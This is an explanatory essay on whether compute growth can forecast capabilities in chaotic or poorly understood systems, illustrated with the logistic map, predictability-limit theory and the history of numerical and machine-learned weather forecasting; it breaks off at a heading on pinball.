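# Can growth in computing power forecast the capabilities of chaotic or poorly understood systems?

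## What is being forecast, and what chaos means

Compute extrapolation is a method of forecasting what machines will be able to do. The forecaster extends the past growth of compute into the future, then uses an assumed relation between compute and performance to predict a capability. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. The totals get large quickly, so people in the field mostly talk in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

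The method predates the current wave of artificial intelligence (AI). IBM's engineers used it to work out how much hardware a machine would need to beat the world chess champion, and later forecasters applied it to machines that could do most human work. Critics, often citing chaos theory, reply that the method fails when a system is nonlinear (its output does not change in proportion to its input), when tiny differences in the system matter a great deal, or when nobody understands the system well enough to know how calculation turns into results. How strong this objection is depends on which system the critic means and what the forecaster has claimed.

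### What a compute forecast assumes

A compute forecast has three links, and it fails if any one of them does.

The first is that compute keeps growing. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gathered historical records for chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. The compute used by chess programs grew by about 38% a year, and that used by Go programs by about 95%. This growth came partly from cheaper chips and partly from bigger budgets, with costs rising by orders of magnitude over long stretches. A trend that depends on budgets can stop for reasons unrelated to computer science.

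The forecaster also has to know how performance depends on compute, and that relation has to keep holding at amounts of compute that nobody has tried. Thompson and colleagues found that compute accounted for between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance in the five fields. Any two things that rise over the same decades will correlate, so the causal claim rests on engineering tests. A weather agency, for example, can give its model twice the computing time and check whether the forecast improves. The three researchers acknowledge that their figures for compute also reflect the changes in method that people made in order to use it. Extending the historical trend therefore assumes that both hardware and methods will keep improving.

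The last link is that the measured performance stands for the capability of interest. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, describes a case where it does not. AI models now forecast the weather about as skilfully as models built on the equations of physics. Tobias Selz and George Craig ran pairs of forecasts whose starting conditions differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. The difference grew fast in the physics-based models, as theory predicts for the real atmosphere, but not in the AI model. The AI model's forecast scores therefore don't show how faithfully it reproduces this behaviour of the atmosphere, although someone who only needs a forecast might reasonably not care.

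Even for a decision as simple as whether to carry an umbrella, a forecast's score doesn't fully measure its usefulness. In an earlier chapter of *Predictability of weather and climate*, Palmer (2006) describes a builder who lays concrete on a night when the forecast promises five degrees, and loses all of it to frost. If the builder's fixed costs are C and a frost would cost him L, he should pour only when the chance of frost is below C/L. A forecast can improve by every meteorological measure without changing that decision.

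### The objection, step by step

Critics rarely set their argument out in full. A fair version runs like this:

1. A compute forecast needs a relation between compute and performance that holds beyond the compute tried so far.
2. The capability depends on a system that is chaotic, or that nobody has modelled faithfully.
3. In a chaotic system a tiny error grows exponentially. In any nonlinear system, a small omission from the model can change the result out of all proportion.
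4. Therefore performance at low compute is no guide to performance at high compute.
5. Therefore the growth of compute does not forecast the capability.

Premise 3 has good support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), a modeller can improve a linear model piece by piece, because better data or a more realistic equation brings a proportionate gain in accuracy. With a nonlinear model, the same kinds of refinement can make the model match the system less closely. This matters for compute because refining models is one of the main uses of additional compute.

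The difficulty is in going from premise 3 to premise 4. Premise 3 is about states, such as where a particle will be or which way a storm will turn. Premise 4 is about performance, which is nearly always an average or total over many games, forecasts or test questions. Such aggregates can be regular even when the single events are not, but they aren't always, and the definition of chaos isn't enough to tell whether a given aggregate will be.

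Premise 2 also groups chaotic systems with poorly understood ones, but a system can be either without being the other, and mathematicians completely understand some chaotic systems.

Critics also disagree about which system is chaotic or poorly understood. Some mean the AI itself. Rounding errors inside a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, either die out or grow rapidly in the early layers of its network. When they grow, two runs on the same prompt can end in different answers. More often, these critics object that the AI is poorly understood. Training sets billions of internal numbers, and nobody can work out from those numbers, or from the compute used to set them, everything the finished model will be able to do.

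Others accept that the AI itself may be orderly enough, but see chaos in the world it has to predict. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) imagine a mind with unlimited compute, bound only by the laws of physics, and ask what it still could not foresee. They conclude that some skills have a low ceiling, so extra compute soon stops improving performance, whatever the earlier trend. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman draw a stronger conclusion from the same idea. They argue that intelligence matters less in long-range plans, where detailed prediction fails and rules of thumb take over, and that people aided by narrow AI could therefore compete with a superintelligence. Their evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. Heninger and Johnson, writing in AI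 Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), think this goes too far, because chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence but hardly to zero, and people can often engineer the chaos out of a system or work around it. Calculating where a curve must flatten is also a forecast, and a more informative one than extending the curve.

The remaining version concerns the human brain, which forecasters have often used as a yardstick. They estimate how much calculation a brain performs and look for the year in which machines will have as much. It is hard to know how much of the brain's detail to include in the estimate. If neurons amplify disturbances among their proteins, and the proteins amplify disturbances among molecules, then there is no natural level at which to stop, and the estimate rises as the modeller includes finer detail. AI Impacts collected estimates ranging from 10^11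 to 10^43 FLOP per second. It remains unclear whether the amplification continues through every level, since the brain seems capable of both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour at most scales. A related worry, the "complexity brake", is that each advance in understanding the brain makes the next one harder.

Evidence against one version may leave the others standing. A tidy record for chess programs has no bearing on neurons.

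### Chaos in one line of algebra

A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so its exact later states become unpredictable. Mathematicians have not settled on one definition of chaos. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most popular test is whether the system has a positive Lyapunov exponent, which measures the average rate at which small differences grow.

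The standard example is the logistic map. It starts with a number x between 0 and 1, which might be an animal population as a share of the largest its habitat could hold. Next year's value is 4x(1−x). Starting at 0.2 gives 0.64, 0.9216, about 0.289, about 0.822, and so on without ever settling. The rule involves no chance, so anyone with the exact starting number can calculate every later value.

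A second run starts at 0.2000000001, a difference of 10^-10 from the first. After ten steps the two runs differ by roughly one part in ten million, and after twenty by one part in ten thousand. After thirty the gap is around a tenth, and by about step 33 the runs are unrelated.

Substituting sin²θ for x shows why. The expression 4x(1−x) becomes 4sin²θcos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ), so each step of the map doubles the angle θ and any error in it. Thirty-three doublings multiply an error by about 8.6 billion, enough to turn 10^-10 into something near 1. The Lyapunov exponent of this map is therefore the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.693 per step.

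The same doubling makes the long run predictable. For nearly every start it spreads the angles evenly round the circle, and the average of sin²θ round a circle is 1/2. So both runs average 1/2, though after step 33 neither is any help in predicting the other. Over ten thousand steps the average will typically land within about 0.004 of that figure. One can go further and predict that x will spend about a fifth of its time below 0.1, another fifth above 0.9, and only about 6% between 0.45 and 0.55. (There are exceptions. A run that starts at exactly 0.75 stays there for ever, but the slightest nudge dislodges it.)

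A Lyapunov exponent is an average, and errors grow faster from some states than from others. In the logistic map, a small error shrinks when x lies between 0.375 and 0.625 and grows up to fourfold near 0 and 1. Errors in weather forecasts also grow unevenly, so forecasters run an ensemble, typically about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points, and treat a wide spread among them as a warning that the atmosphere is less predictable than usual. The ensemble yields useful probabilities. Partly on these grounds, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that "the idea that chaotic systems are unpredictable is a myth".

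### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state with a small error ε₀. If errors grow at the Lyapunov rate λ, then after a time t the error is

ε(t) = ε₀ · exp(λt).

The forecast stops being useful when this reaches some tolerance Δ, the largest error the user can live with. Setting ε(t) equal to Δ, taking logarithms and solving for t gives the forecast range:

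t = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/ε₀).

For the logistic map, with a tolerance of 1 and a starting error of 10^-10, this comes to 33.2 steps. Measuring the starting value ten times more precisely extends the range to 36.5 steps. Each further factor of ten in precision also adds ln(10)/λ, or 3.3 steps, however good the measurement already was, so a millionfold improvement adds about twenty steps.

The same result is simpler in terms of the error doubling time, ln(2)/λ, which is how long a small error takes to double. Each tenfold increase in precision extends the forecast by about 3.3 doubling times. The formula holds only while the error is small. Once two runs differ as much as two randomly chosen states would, the gap between them stops growing.

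How discouraging this is depends on the doubling time. Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems, each with only a few variables, and found that large general-purpose machine-learning models could predict accurately for up to two dozen Lyapunov times (a Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7). By the formula, a forecast of that length requires a starting error of about 4×10^-11 of the tolerance, which is possible with computer-generated data but far more precise than any thermometer reading.

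The meteorologist Edward Lorenz, whose work in the 1960s launched the modern study of chaos, estimated in *Climatic Predictability* (1975) that small errors in the atmosphere double every two to four days. With a three-day doubling time, the formula would give about ten extra days of forecast for every tenfold gain in precision. The real gain is smaller because errors in small eddies double faster than errors in large storms. Each refinement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before, and the range approaches a limit of about two weeks, however fine the measurement. The formula is best read as an estimate of the forecast range in a simple chaotic system and an upper estimate in a turbulent one.

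### What more compute buys

Precision is one thing and compute another, but there is a bridge between them. Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute cuts the starting error by some fixed factor. The forecast range then grows by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in compute. These are logarithmic returns:

performance = a + b · log₁₀(compute).

If compute also grows by a constant percentage every year, performance improves linearly. Heninger and Johnson suggest that something like this explains the steady improvement of short-range weather forecasts, with exponentially more compute spent on a problem that gets exponentially harder. This counts against the objection above, because here chaos makes the returns on compute regular enough to extrapolate, even though it also makes them so poor.

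The usual alternative is a power law:

performance = A · compute^γ.

Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies performance by the same factor, 10^γ, instead of adding the same amount. Most scaling laws for language models, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error in predicting text to its compute, size or data, are power laws. Economists also tend to assume power laws. Thompson and colleagues argue that the logarithmic form describes their five fields better, but when they fitted power laws to the same data, they got exponents (γ) between 0.02 and 0.11. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute improves performance by 12%.

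With exponents as small as these, a power law is hard to distinguish from a logarithmic curve. If a score rises from 100 to 178 while compute grows by five orders of magnitude, a power law with an exponent of 0.05 and a logarithmic curve can both pass through those two points. Between them, the curves never differ by more than six points, which ordinary scatter in the data would easily hide. After another five orders of magnitude, the power law gives 316 and the logarithmic curve 256. The same difficulty appears in the records that Thompson and colleagues assembled, where the logarithmic form explains more of the variation in oil drilling (85% against 78%) but the power law explains more in Go (63% against 49%). Even these percentages are not strictly comparable, because the logarithmic form is fitted to performance and the power law to the logarithm of performance.

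The oil figures show how a good fit can mislead. At BP, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of exploratory offshore wells that struck oil. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, so the fitted slope alone implies that the success rate rose by more than 200 percentage points, which is impossible. The slope makes sense only together with a second fitted trend, a loss of 14 points a year as the easy sites ran out. Nothing about this is chaotic, but the formula, which describes the past well, cannot hold for long if either trend changes.

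### When the behaviour itself changes

Extrapolation can also fail in the logistic map for a reason unrelated to sensitivity to small errors. If we replace the 4 with an adjustable number r, the rule becomes x → r·x(1−x), and r can stand for whatever is growing.

When r is below 1, the population dies out. When r is between 1 and 3, it settles at 1−1/r, whatever its starting value. That gives 0.333 at r = 1.5, 0.5 at r = 2, 0.6 at r = 2.5 and 0.655 at r = 2.9. The curve is smooth and rises more slowly as r increases. A forecaster who had only these values would feel safe extending it to r = 3.3, which gives 0.697.

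At r = 3.3, x alternates for ever between about 0.479 and 0.824 instead of settling on one value. The steady state lost its stability at r = 3, and a two-step cycle took its place. The system is still not chaotic, since small errors die away and anyone who knows the rule can predict x exactly a thousand steps ahead. Only the extrapolation has failed, and averaging x does not fix it. The average over the cycle is about 0.65, lower than the value at r = 2.9, so a quantity that had been rising has begun to fall.

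The cycle doubles to four values near r = 3.449 and to eight near 3.544, and further doublings follow at ever smaller intervals until chaos sets in near 3.57. Beyond that point, some values of r still give regular behaviour. In a narrow band just above r = 3.828, for example, x repeats a cycle of three values, with chaos on either side. At r = 4, the average is reliably 1/2, whereas the old curve would have given 0.75.

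A shift of this kind is a regime change, in which the system begins to behave differently or people change the method they use, and the old relation between input and output no longer holds. The equation for the logistic map can be used to find where the changes occur, but a forecaster who has only the earlier data has no such warning. Lorenz gave a climate example. Some simple models use the Earth's temperature to calculate how much sunlight it reflects, based on a relation fitted to observations. But all the standard observations come from a warm period between ice ages, and the relation may have been different when ice covered much more of the land. People wanted to use such models to study ice ages, and Lorenz advised caution in doing so.

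### Weather, climate and two kinds of prediction

Lorenz distinguished two kinds of prediction to explain how anyone could predict the climate in fifty years when no one can predict the weather on a given day next year. The first kind follows the order of events in time, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal or this century colder than the last. The second ignores chronology and concerns how the statistics would differ under different conditions, such as how the climate would change if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Later writers have drawn the boundary slightly differently. Brayshaw (2018), in *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability*, treats forecasting a particular state from a known start, such as tomorrow's weather, as an initial-condition problem, and forecasting how the statistics respond to changed circumstances, as in long-term climate projection,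 as a boundary-condition problem.

Brayshaw illustrates both with Lorenz's 1963 toy atmosphere, which has three variables. Its path loops around two lobes, crossing from one to the other at irregular intervals. Suppose an observer measures two of the variables, each to within 1 unit, and cannot measure the third. Some of the paths that fit those measurements soon end up in the left lobe and others stay in the right, and the error grows from 1 unit to about 30. A forecast of the state is then worthless. Brayshaw next adds a small constant push to the equations and runs the model for a long time with and without it. The share of time the system spends at each value shifts visibly. The effect of the push on these statistics is predictable, although the path is no more predictable than before.

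Most compute forecasts resemble the second exercise. They predict how average performance will change when one condition, the amount of compute, changes. Few forecasters claim to know what a future system will do on a particular occasion. To that extent, showing that single outcomes are chaotic does not refute their forecasts.

The resemblance has some serious limits. A system's statistics are predictable only if they are stable. Heninger and Johnson point out that in some chaotic systems even the statistics depend on how the system starts, and in others they drift unpredictably. Lorenz had worried about the same thing. He thought a system might have two possible climates and stay in one forever, or stay in one for a long time and then switch without any outside cause. He thought the alternation of ice ages and warm periods might be an example of such switching.

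Climate scientists also have physical equations they can run under changed conditions, which AI forecasters mostly lack. A compute forecast is usually a statistical model in Brayshaw's sense, meaning that it finds a relation in past data and assumes the relation will stay fixed. Brayshaw warns that such models may be a poor guide once conditions move outside the historical record, and people extrapolate compute in order to forecast outside that record. A long run of smooth data is less reassuring than it looks. Lorenz noticed that the slow swings that make the next decade easy to predict also make any single decade a poor sample of the long run, so a forecaster with fifteen years of good data may have measured only one regime, even if very accurately.

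## Weather forecasting: a chaotic system predicted better with more computing

Weather is a good test of the claim that chaos stops people from extrapolating the benefits of compute, because hardly anyone disputes that the atmosphere is chaotic, and forecasters have checked their predictions against the actual weather every day for decades. Forecasts have improved slowly and steadily. Theorists described a limit to this improvement in the 1960s, before most of it took place.

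### How a computer forecasts the weather

At the start of the twentieth century, Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed that forecasters measure the present state of the atmosphere, then use the laws governing motion, heat and gases to calculate what comes next. Numerical weather prediction still works this way. Nobody can solve the equations exactly, so modellers divide the atmosphere into boxes, give each one a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind, and calculate how these change over a few minutes. They then repeat the calculation from each new result until the forecast covers days or weeks. In *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) estimate that each time step requires calculations at about half a billion points.

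Weather models represent anything smaller than a grid box, such as a single thundercloud, with a parameterization, an approximate formula for its average effect.

Estimating the starting state takes a large calculation of its own. Satellites, balloons, ships, aircraft and ground stations supply around ten million usable observations a day, spread unevenly over the globe. In a process called data assimilation, forecasters start with a short forecast made a few hours earlier and adjust it until the model's path through the last several hours agrees with the observations, allowing for likely errors in both the forecast and the observations. At the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which has long had the leading global model, this takes about 100 iterations over a 12-hour window.

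A group in Princeton made the first forecasts on an electronic computer in 1950, testing them on past weather. By one common measure of error, three of the four forecasts were less accurate than assuming that the weather would not change. Forecasters in Stockholm produced the first real-time computer forecasts in 1954, but computers did not become fast enough to handle the full equations until the 1970s.

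### Why finer forecasts cost so much

Halving the width of the boxes multiplies the work by eight, the figure Thompson and colleagues give for each doubling of resolution. The globe needs four times as many columns of boxes, and the time step also has to halve, because air crosses a narrower box sooner and the calculation would otherwise become unstable. ECMWF's boxes shrank from 210 kilometres across in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, and by the eightfold rule this change alone multiplied the work by almost 13,000. Meteorologists would like to reach one kilometre, with more vertical levels and more variables, which would take a further increase in computing power of about 2,000 times.

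Chaos also increases the computing needed, since running an ensemble of forecasts can multiply it by 50 to 100. In 2015, a single ten-day forecast on ECMWF's finest grid covered two million columns in 1,440 steps, or about 2.9 billion column calculations. Adding a 50-member ensemble on a coarser grid brought the total to about 40 billion, so most of the computing went into estimating the forecast's uncertainty. ECMWF ran the full set twice a day, taking around two and a half hours each time.

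By then, the cost of electricity, much more than chaos, made it doubtful that compute could keep growing at the old rate. Bauer and colleagues expected future forecasting systems to be computing tasks 100 to 1,000 times larger and to need about ten times the electric power. They thought a centre like ECMWF might afford 20 megawatts at most.

### Four decades of scores

Meteorologists usually score a global forecast by its anomaly correlation, which measures how closely the predicted departures from the seasonal average match the real ones. They count a forecast as useful while the correlation stays above 60%. According to Bauer and colleagues, forecasts for three to ten days ahead gained about one day of range per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Hurricane forecasts improved at a similar pace. In the Atlantic, the average error in a storm's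 predicted position five days ahead was smaller in 2016 than the error two days ahead was in 1990.

The computing power used for weather forecasting has grown about tenfold every five years since the 1980s. Forecasts gained about one day of range per decade, so each extra day came with roughly 100 times as much compute. Logarithmic returns like these are expected in a chaotic system.

Thompson and colleagues used records from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to measure the link between computing power and forecast accuracy. As in the other fields they studied, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute. They measured performance by the average error in forecasts of daily maximum and minimum temperature, and compute by the capacity of NOAA's supercomputers. Between 1972 and 2017, the error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 to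 3.0 degrees Fahrenheit. Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with about a third of a degree less error in both three-day and seven-day forecasts. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in error that the fitted line accounts for. The last two columns give results from the same analysis applied to changes from one data point to the next.

| Days ahead | Change in error per tenfold compute (°F) | R² | Data points | Same, using changes only (°F) | R², using changes only |
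|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.33 | 0.94 | 22 | −0.21 | 0.37 |
| 4 | −0.35 | 0.90 | 22 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| 5 | −0.33 | 0.92 | 22 | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| 6 | −0.36 | 0.76 | 18 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| 7 | −0.30 | 0.73 | 18 | −0.17 | 0.03 |

The fitted lines agree fairly well with the rule of a day per decade. On those lines, a seven-day forecast in 2017 had an error of about 5 degrees, the same as a three-day forecast in the mid-1980s, which is a gain of four days in a little over thirty years.

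The same lines give absurd results when extended far enough. The three-day error would reach zero after compute grows another billionfold, which would take about fifty years at the historical rate. A power law fits the three-day data almost as well (R² of 0.92, against 0.94 for the line) and predicts an error of 1.4 degrees at that point. The data are not enough to tell which curve is right, but the two predictions differ by only about a tenth of a degree for the next tenfold increase in compute.

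### What two rising lines can prove

An R² of 0.94 is not strong evidence that compute caused the improvement, because NOAA's computing power grew so regularly that the calendar year alone accounts for 98% of the variation in its logarithm. Plotting forecast error against the logarithm of compute is therefore almost the same as plotting it against the date. Anything else that improved steadily over those decades, such as satellite coverage or knowledge of clouds, would have fitted about as well.

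Statisticians often deal with shared trends by checking whether changes in one series go with changes in the other. Thompson and colleagues did this and found a statistically significant link only for three-day forecasts, and it was weaker than before. For four to seven days ahead, the estimates had the expected sign but were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test is harsh because it assumes that a new computer improves forecasts immediately, whereas modellers may need years to make full use of one. With around 20 noisy data points, it could also easily miss a real effect. Still, it gives little support for a causal link beyond day three.

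The three researchers base their case for causation on other evidence. They cite the engineering test of extra computing time described earlier, whose results inform decisions on funding for new machines. They also argue that owners of such systems, who spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them, could have kept the same performance and paid less each year if the extra compute had made no difference. The engineering test is much stronger evidence because it changes only the amount of compute, whereas the spending mostly shows what the buyers believed. But the test shows only what the next doubling will do for an existing model, which doesn't establish that compute drove fifty years of progress.

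Direct evidence shows that forecast quality depended on more than computing power. In the 1980s, forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere were clearly worse than those for the Northern, even though the same models on the same machines produced both. The south had far fewer weather stations and balloons. The gap closed around 1999, after forecasters learned to use satellite data properly.

A bad forecast for Europe in February 2014 shows how much a few missing observations can matter. Six days ahead, the model put a large atmospheric wave in the wrong place. Researchers traced much of the error to the tropical East Pacific, where there were few wind measurements, a gap that a faster computer would not have filled. When they reran the forecast and held that region close to its true state, the error over Europe fell by about half.

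The effects of computing and observations are still hard to separate. The assimilation method that made the satellite data so valuable took more than ten years to develop and requires a lot of computing. ECMWF introduced it in 1997, and other centres followed between 2000 and 2009. Better models also make more observations usable, because forecasters can compare the observations with the models more accurately. Bauer and colleagues consider the contributions too interdependent to separate neatly. The historical slope therefore reflects the combined effect of computers, satellites and research.

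### Why the range has a ceiling

The two-week limit on weather prediction began as a rough extrapolation. In 1966, a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney reported experiments with some of the first computer models of the global atmosphere. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (Shen et al., 2024) traces the limit to one of these, the Mintz–Arakawa model, in which small errors doubled every five days and so would grow about sevenfold in two weeks. Shen and colleagues call the two-week limit a hypothesis and compare it to Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles at a regular interval.

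If errors take a fixed time to double, the formula given earlier sets no final limit on forecast range. Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere does have a limit, beyond which better measurement adds no more days. Palmer points out that this limit is what Lorenz originally meant by the butterfly effect. It cannot appear in Lorenz's better-known 1963 model, because that model leaves out how large and small movements of air affect one another.

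The argument depends on how quickly an error spreads from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large. Small eddies turn over faster than big ones, so errors pass through them sooner. ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017) gives a short version of the mathematics. If the energy of the flow falls with decreasing eddy size as k^(−p), where k is the number of waves per unit of distance, the time needed for each doubling in size is proportional to

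k^((p−3)/2).

Turbulence often has p = 5/3. Halving the size of the eddies then multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. If an error takes a time T to pass through the largest step, an error that begins in ever smaller eddies takes

T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = 2.7T.

The sum is finite, so the forecast range is too. A forecaster who eliminates errors in all but the smallest eddies gains only the last few terms of the series, which extend the range very little because the first ten terms make up 99% of the total.

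At this point, each halving of the grid spacing still takes eight times as much compute but adds only 63% as much forecast range as the previous halving. These returns are worse than logarithmic.

If p is 3 or more, however, the terms don't shrink and there is no limit. The atmosphere's energy spectrum is close to the steep p = 3 form at large scales and changes to the shallower 5/3 form at around 400 kilometres. Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model*, discuss a related objection, that Lorenz used equations for two-dimensional flow while emphasising results for the 5/3 spectrum. Later work with other turbulence models supported Lorenz's general conclusion, but it remains unclear how closely such models describe the atmosphere. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that the starting errors in simulations of two winter storms were greatest at the largest scales. Such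 forecasts may often fail because of these large-scale errors, well before errors in the smallest eddies have had time to grow and spread to larger scales.

### How many days are left

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, used ECMWF's 9-kilometre model to look for the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. They ran ten forecasts from each of six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. The forecasts in each group began from slightly different states, with differences as large as the real uncertainty in the measurements. They then repeated this with differences one-tenth as large. They wanted to know how long the forecasts in a group took to become as different from each other as the weather on randomly chosen days.

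It took 10 to 12 days with realistic errors and 14 or 15 with the smaller errors. By the 60% threshold, forecasts stayed useful for about 10 days with realistic errors and 13 to 15 with the smaller ones. Cutting today's starting errors by a fifth would extend the forecast range by about one day, halving them would add about two days, and cutting them to a tenth would add up to five.

The results closely fit an equation that goes back to Lorenz (1982):

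dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε).

Here ε is the error as a fraction of its largest possible value. The α term describes large-scale errors, which grow in proportion to their size. The β term stands for the error that storm clouds and other small-scale processes keep adding, however good the starting state was. If β is zero, small errors grow exponentially and better measurement always helps. If β is above zero, then even a forecast with no starting error reaches any given level of error after a finite time:

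t = ln[(αε + β) / (β(1 − ε))] / (α + β).

When Zhang and colleagues put a starting error of one part in ten billion into the fitted equation, the forecast range was almost no longer than with the tenfold improvement. Further refinement might add only hours, or even minutes.

These experiments compare a model with itself, so they leave out the differences between the model and the real atmosphere. Other estimates of the limit vary somewhat with the model and the definition used. In some simulations with fine grids, the limit is about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. It also depends on the scale of what is being forecast. Zhang and colleagues found a limit of under three days for features less than 200 kilometres across. Averages over large areas and long periods are predictable for much longer, and Bauer and colleagues put the limit for unusual patterns in the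 global circulation at about a season.

Zhang and colleagues think forecasts can be extended by another three to five days, which would take thirty to fifty years at a day per decade. So the old trend could continue for some time even if the limit is real. But a forecaster couldn't predict the limit from past scores alone, because progress need not slow much before reaching it. The evidence for the limit comes from experiments on the models and from the theory of turbulence.

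### A challenge to the two-week limit

Since the early 2020s, meteorologists have also had models that learn to forecast from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. Google DeepMind trained one of these, GraphCast, on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. Given two states of the atmosphere six hours apart, GraphCast predicts the state six hours after the second, and users feed each prediction back in to forecast further ahead.

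In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) used GraphCast to test whether any starting state could produce a good forecast well beyond two weeks. They made a forecast, compared it with what happened, and calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error. They nudged those numbers to reduce the error and tried again, hundreds of times. To keep the search manageable, they first fitted two days of weather, then lengthened the period three days at a time.

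They did this for 732 forecasts, two for every day of 2020. Ten days ahead, the average squared error was 86% lower than in ordinary GraphCast forecasts, and the worst case improved by 77%. For 61 of the dates, they extended the forecasts to 32 days using more precise arithmetic. Those forecasts stayed above the 60% threshold for 27.5 days and had some detectable skill until day 33.

None of these was a forecast in the usual sense, because Vonich and Hakim needed to know the later weather to find the starting states. They say they have no way of finding such states in advance, and claim only that the states exist. GraphCast's grid is too coarse to include small eddies, so if errors in small eddies ruin the large-scale forecast within two weeks, no starting state on that grid should follow the real atmosphere for a month. Vonich and Hakim infer that the small scales may have only a weak effect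 on the large ones.

That conclusion is open to doubt because GraphCast is itself chaotic. Small differences between two of its forecasts double about once a day, so a small change to the starting state can greatly alter the forecast later on. Someone who knows the outcome can therefore adjust the starting state to make up for later disturbances that nobody could have foreseen, including those from small eddies. Vonich and Hakim's best answer is that the starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it has to reproduce, which leaves little room for such adjustments. They are probably easier to make than that percentage suggests, because the weather at one place and time closely resembles the weather nearby and a few hours later.

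A better test is to give the same starting states to a different model. Vonich and Hakim did this with Pangu-Weather, a learned model with a different design. At day four, the improvement was 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. Much of the gain in GraphCast had therefore come from compensating for that model's own faults, although Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information. In an earlier study of a single heatwave in 2021, they had found similar ten-day improvements in both models, but the larger sample did not confirm this.

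The corrections make some physical sense because, on average, they strengthen the tropical circulation, which other researchers think is too weak in the reanalysis. But adding this average correction to every starting state reduces the error by only 1% to 2%. Nearly all of the benefit comes from adjustments specific to each date, which largely change within a day or two.

Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, question whether learned models can settle the matter. They extended their earlier Pangu-Weather experiment to six learned models and compared them with ICON, a physics-based model. All the runs started from the weather of 26 June 2021, with initial differences a thousandth as large as the usual uncertainty. In the highest-resolution version of ICON, the energy of these differences grew about 100,000-fold in twelve hours, mostly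 where it was raining.

None of the learned models behaved like this. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, the differences grew slowly from the start, as if better measurement could extend a forecast without limit. GraphCast and some others showed fast early growth, and GraphCast's results implied a plausible limit of 15 to 17 days. But this growth had no connection with rainfall. In two of the models it vanished when Selz and Craig ran them on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip, because it came from rounding errors.

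Selz and Craig think the cause lies in the training data. The reanalysis used for training has errors about a thousand times larger than the disturbances they tested, so it contains no examples of what such small disturbances do. Larger models and different designs made no difference. In ICON, by contrast, the forecast range grew steadily as the starting error fell to about a tenth of today's, then levelled off at 12 or 13 days as the error fell further.

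Selz and Craig have the stronger case that a limit exists, because their physics-based model reproduces the process in question and GraphCast does not. But they used a single starting date, and the finest version of ICON needed too much computing for the long runs that gave the figure of 12 or 13 days. ICON is also a simulation, whereas Vonich and Hakim matched their forecasts to a record of real weather. If someone finds starting states that work equally well in several independent models, the two-week limit will look much less certain.

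### Less computing for each forecast

Learned models have more immediately changed how much computing a given accuracy requires. ICON, a physics-based model, takes 150 steps on its coarsest grid and 4,800 on its finest to advance the weather by six hours, while GraphCast, a learned model, takes one. In Vonich and Hakim's experiment, the search for a single starting state ran GraphCast 575 times, simulating about 6,850 days of weather, and traced each error back to its source. The search took about four hours on one graphics chip. A physics-based model of similar skill usually needs a supercomputer, though the comparison is not exact because GraphCast's grid in that experiment was much coarser than a weather agency's.

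Some of the computing now happens before forecasting begins. Developers have to train the model, and the reanalysis they train it on comes from decades of physics-based modelling and data assimilation. This work is largely done once, while an agency makes new forecasts every day.

Selz and Craig report that weather services were using learned models widely by June 2026. Pangu-Weather was the first to do slightly better than ECMWF's physics-based model, and others followed. Selz and Craig found no sign that the learned models' missing butterfly effect harms everyday forecasts, because today's measurement errors have a much larger effect. They caution that it might matter in rare situations, such as when a tropical cyclone moves into the middle latitudes. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) ran eight learned models for a simulated year each.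 They found that such models are excellent up to about 15 days but often break down over longer periods. Some become numerically unstable, some stop reproducing the seasons, and some build up too much energy at small scales.

The NOAA data end in 2017, before these developments. Someone who extended the fitted line from there would have assumed that improving forecasts by another third of a degree required ten times as much compute, as it had for decades. Learned models used a different method and reached similar accuracy with far less computing per forecast, so the line overestimated the computing needed for a good forecast.

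## Pinball: limits that chaos sets for any predictor

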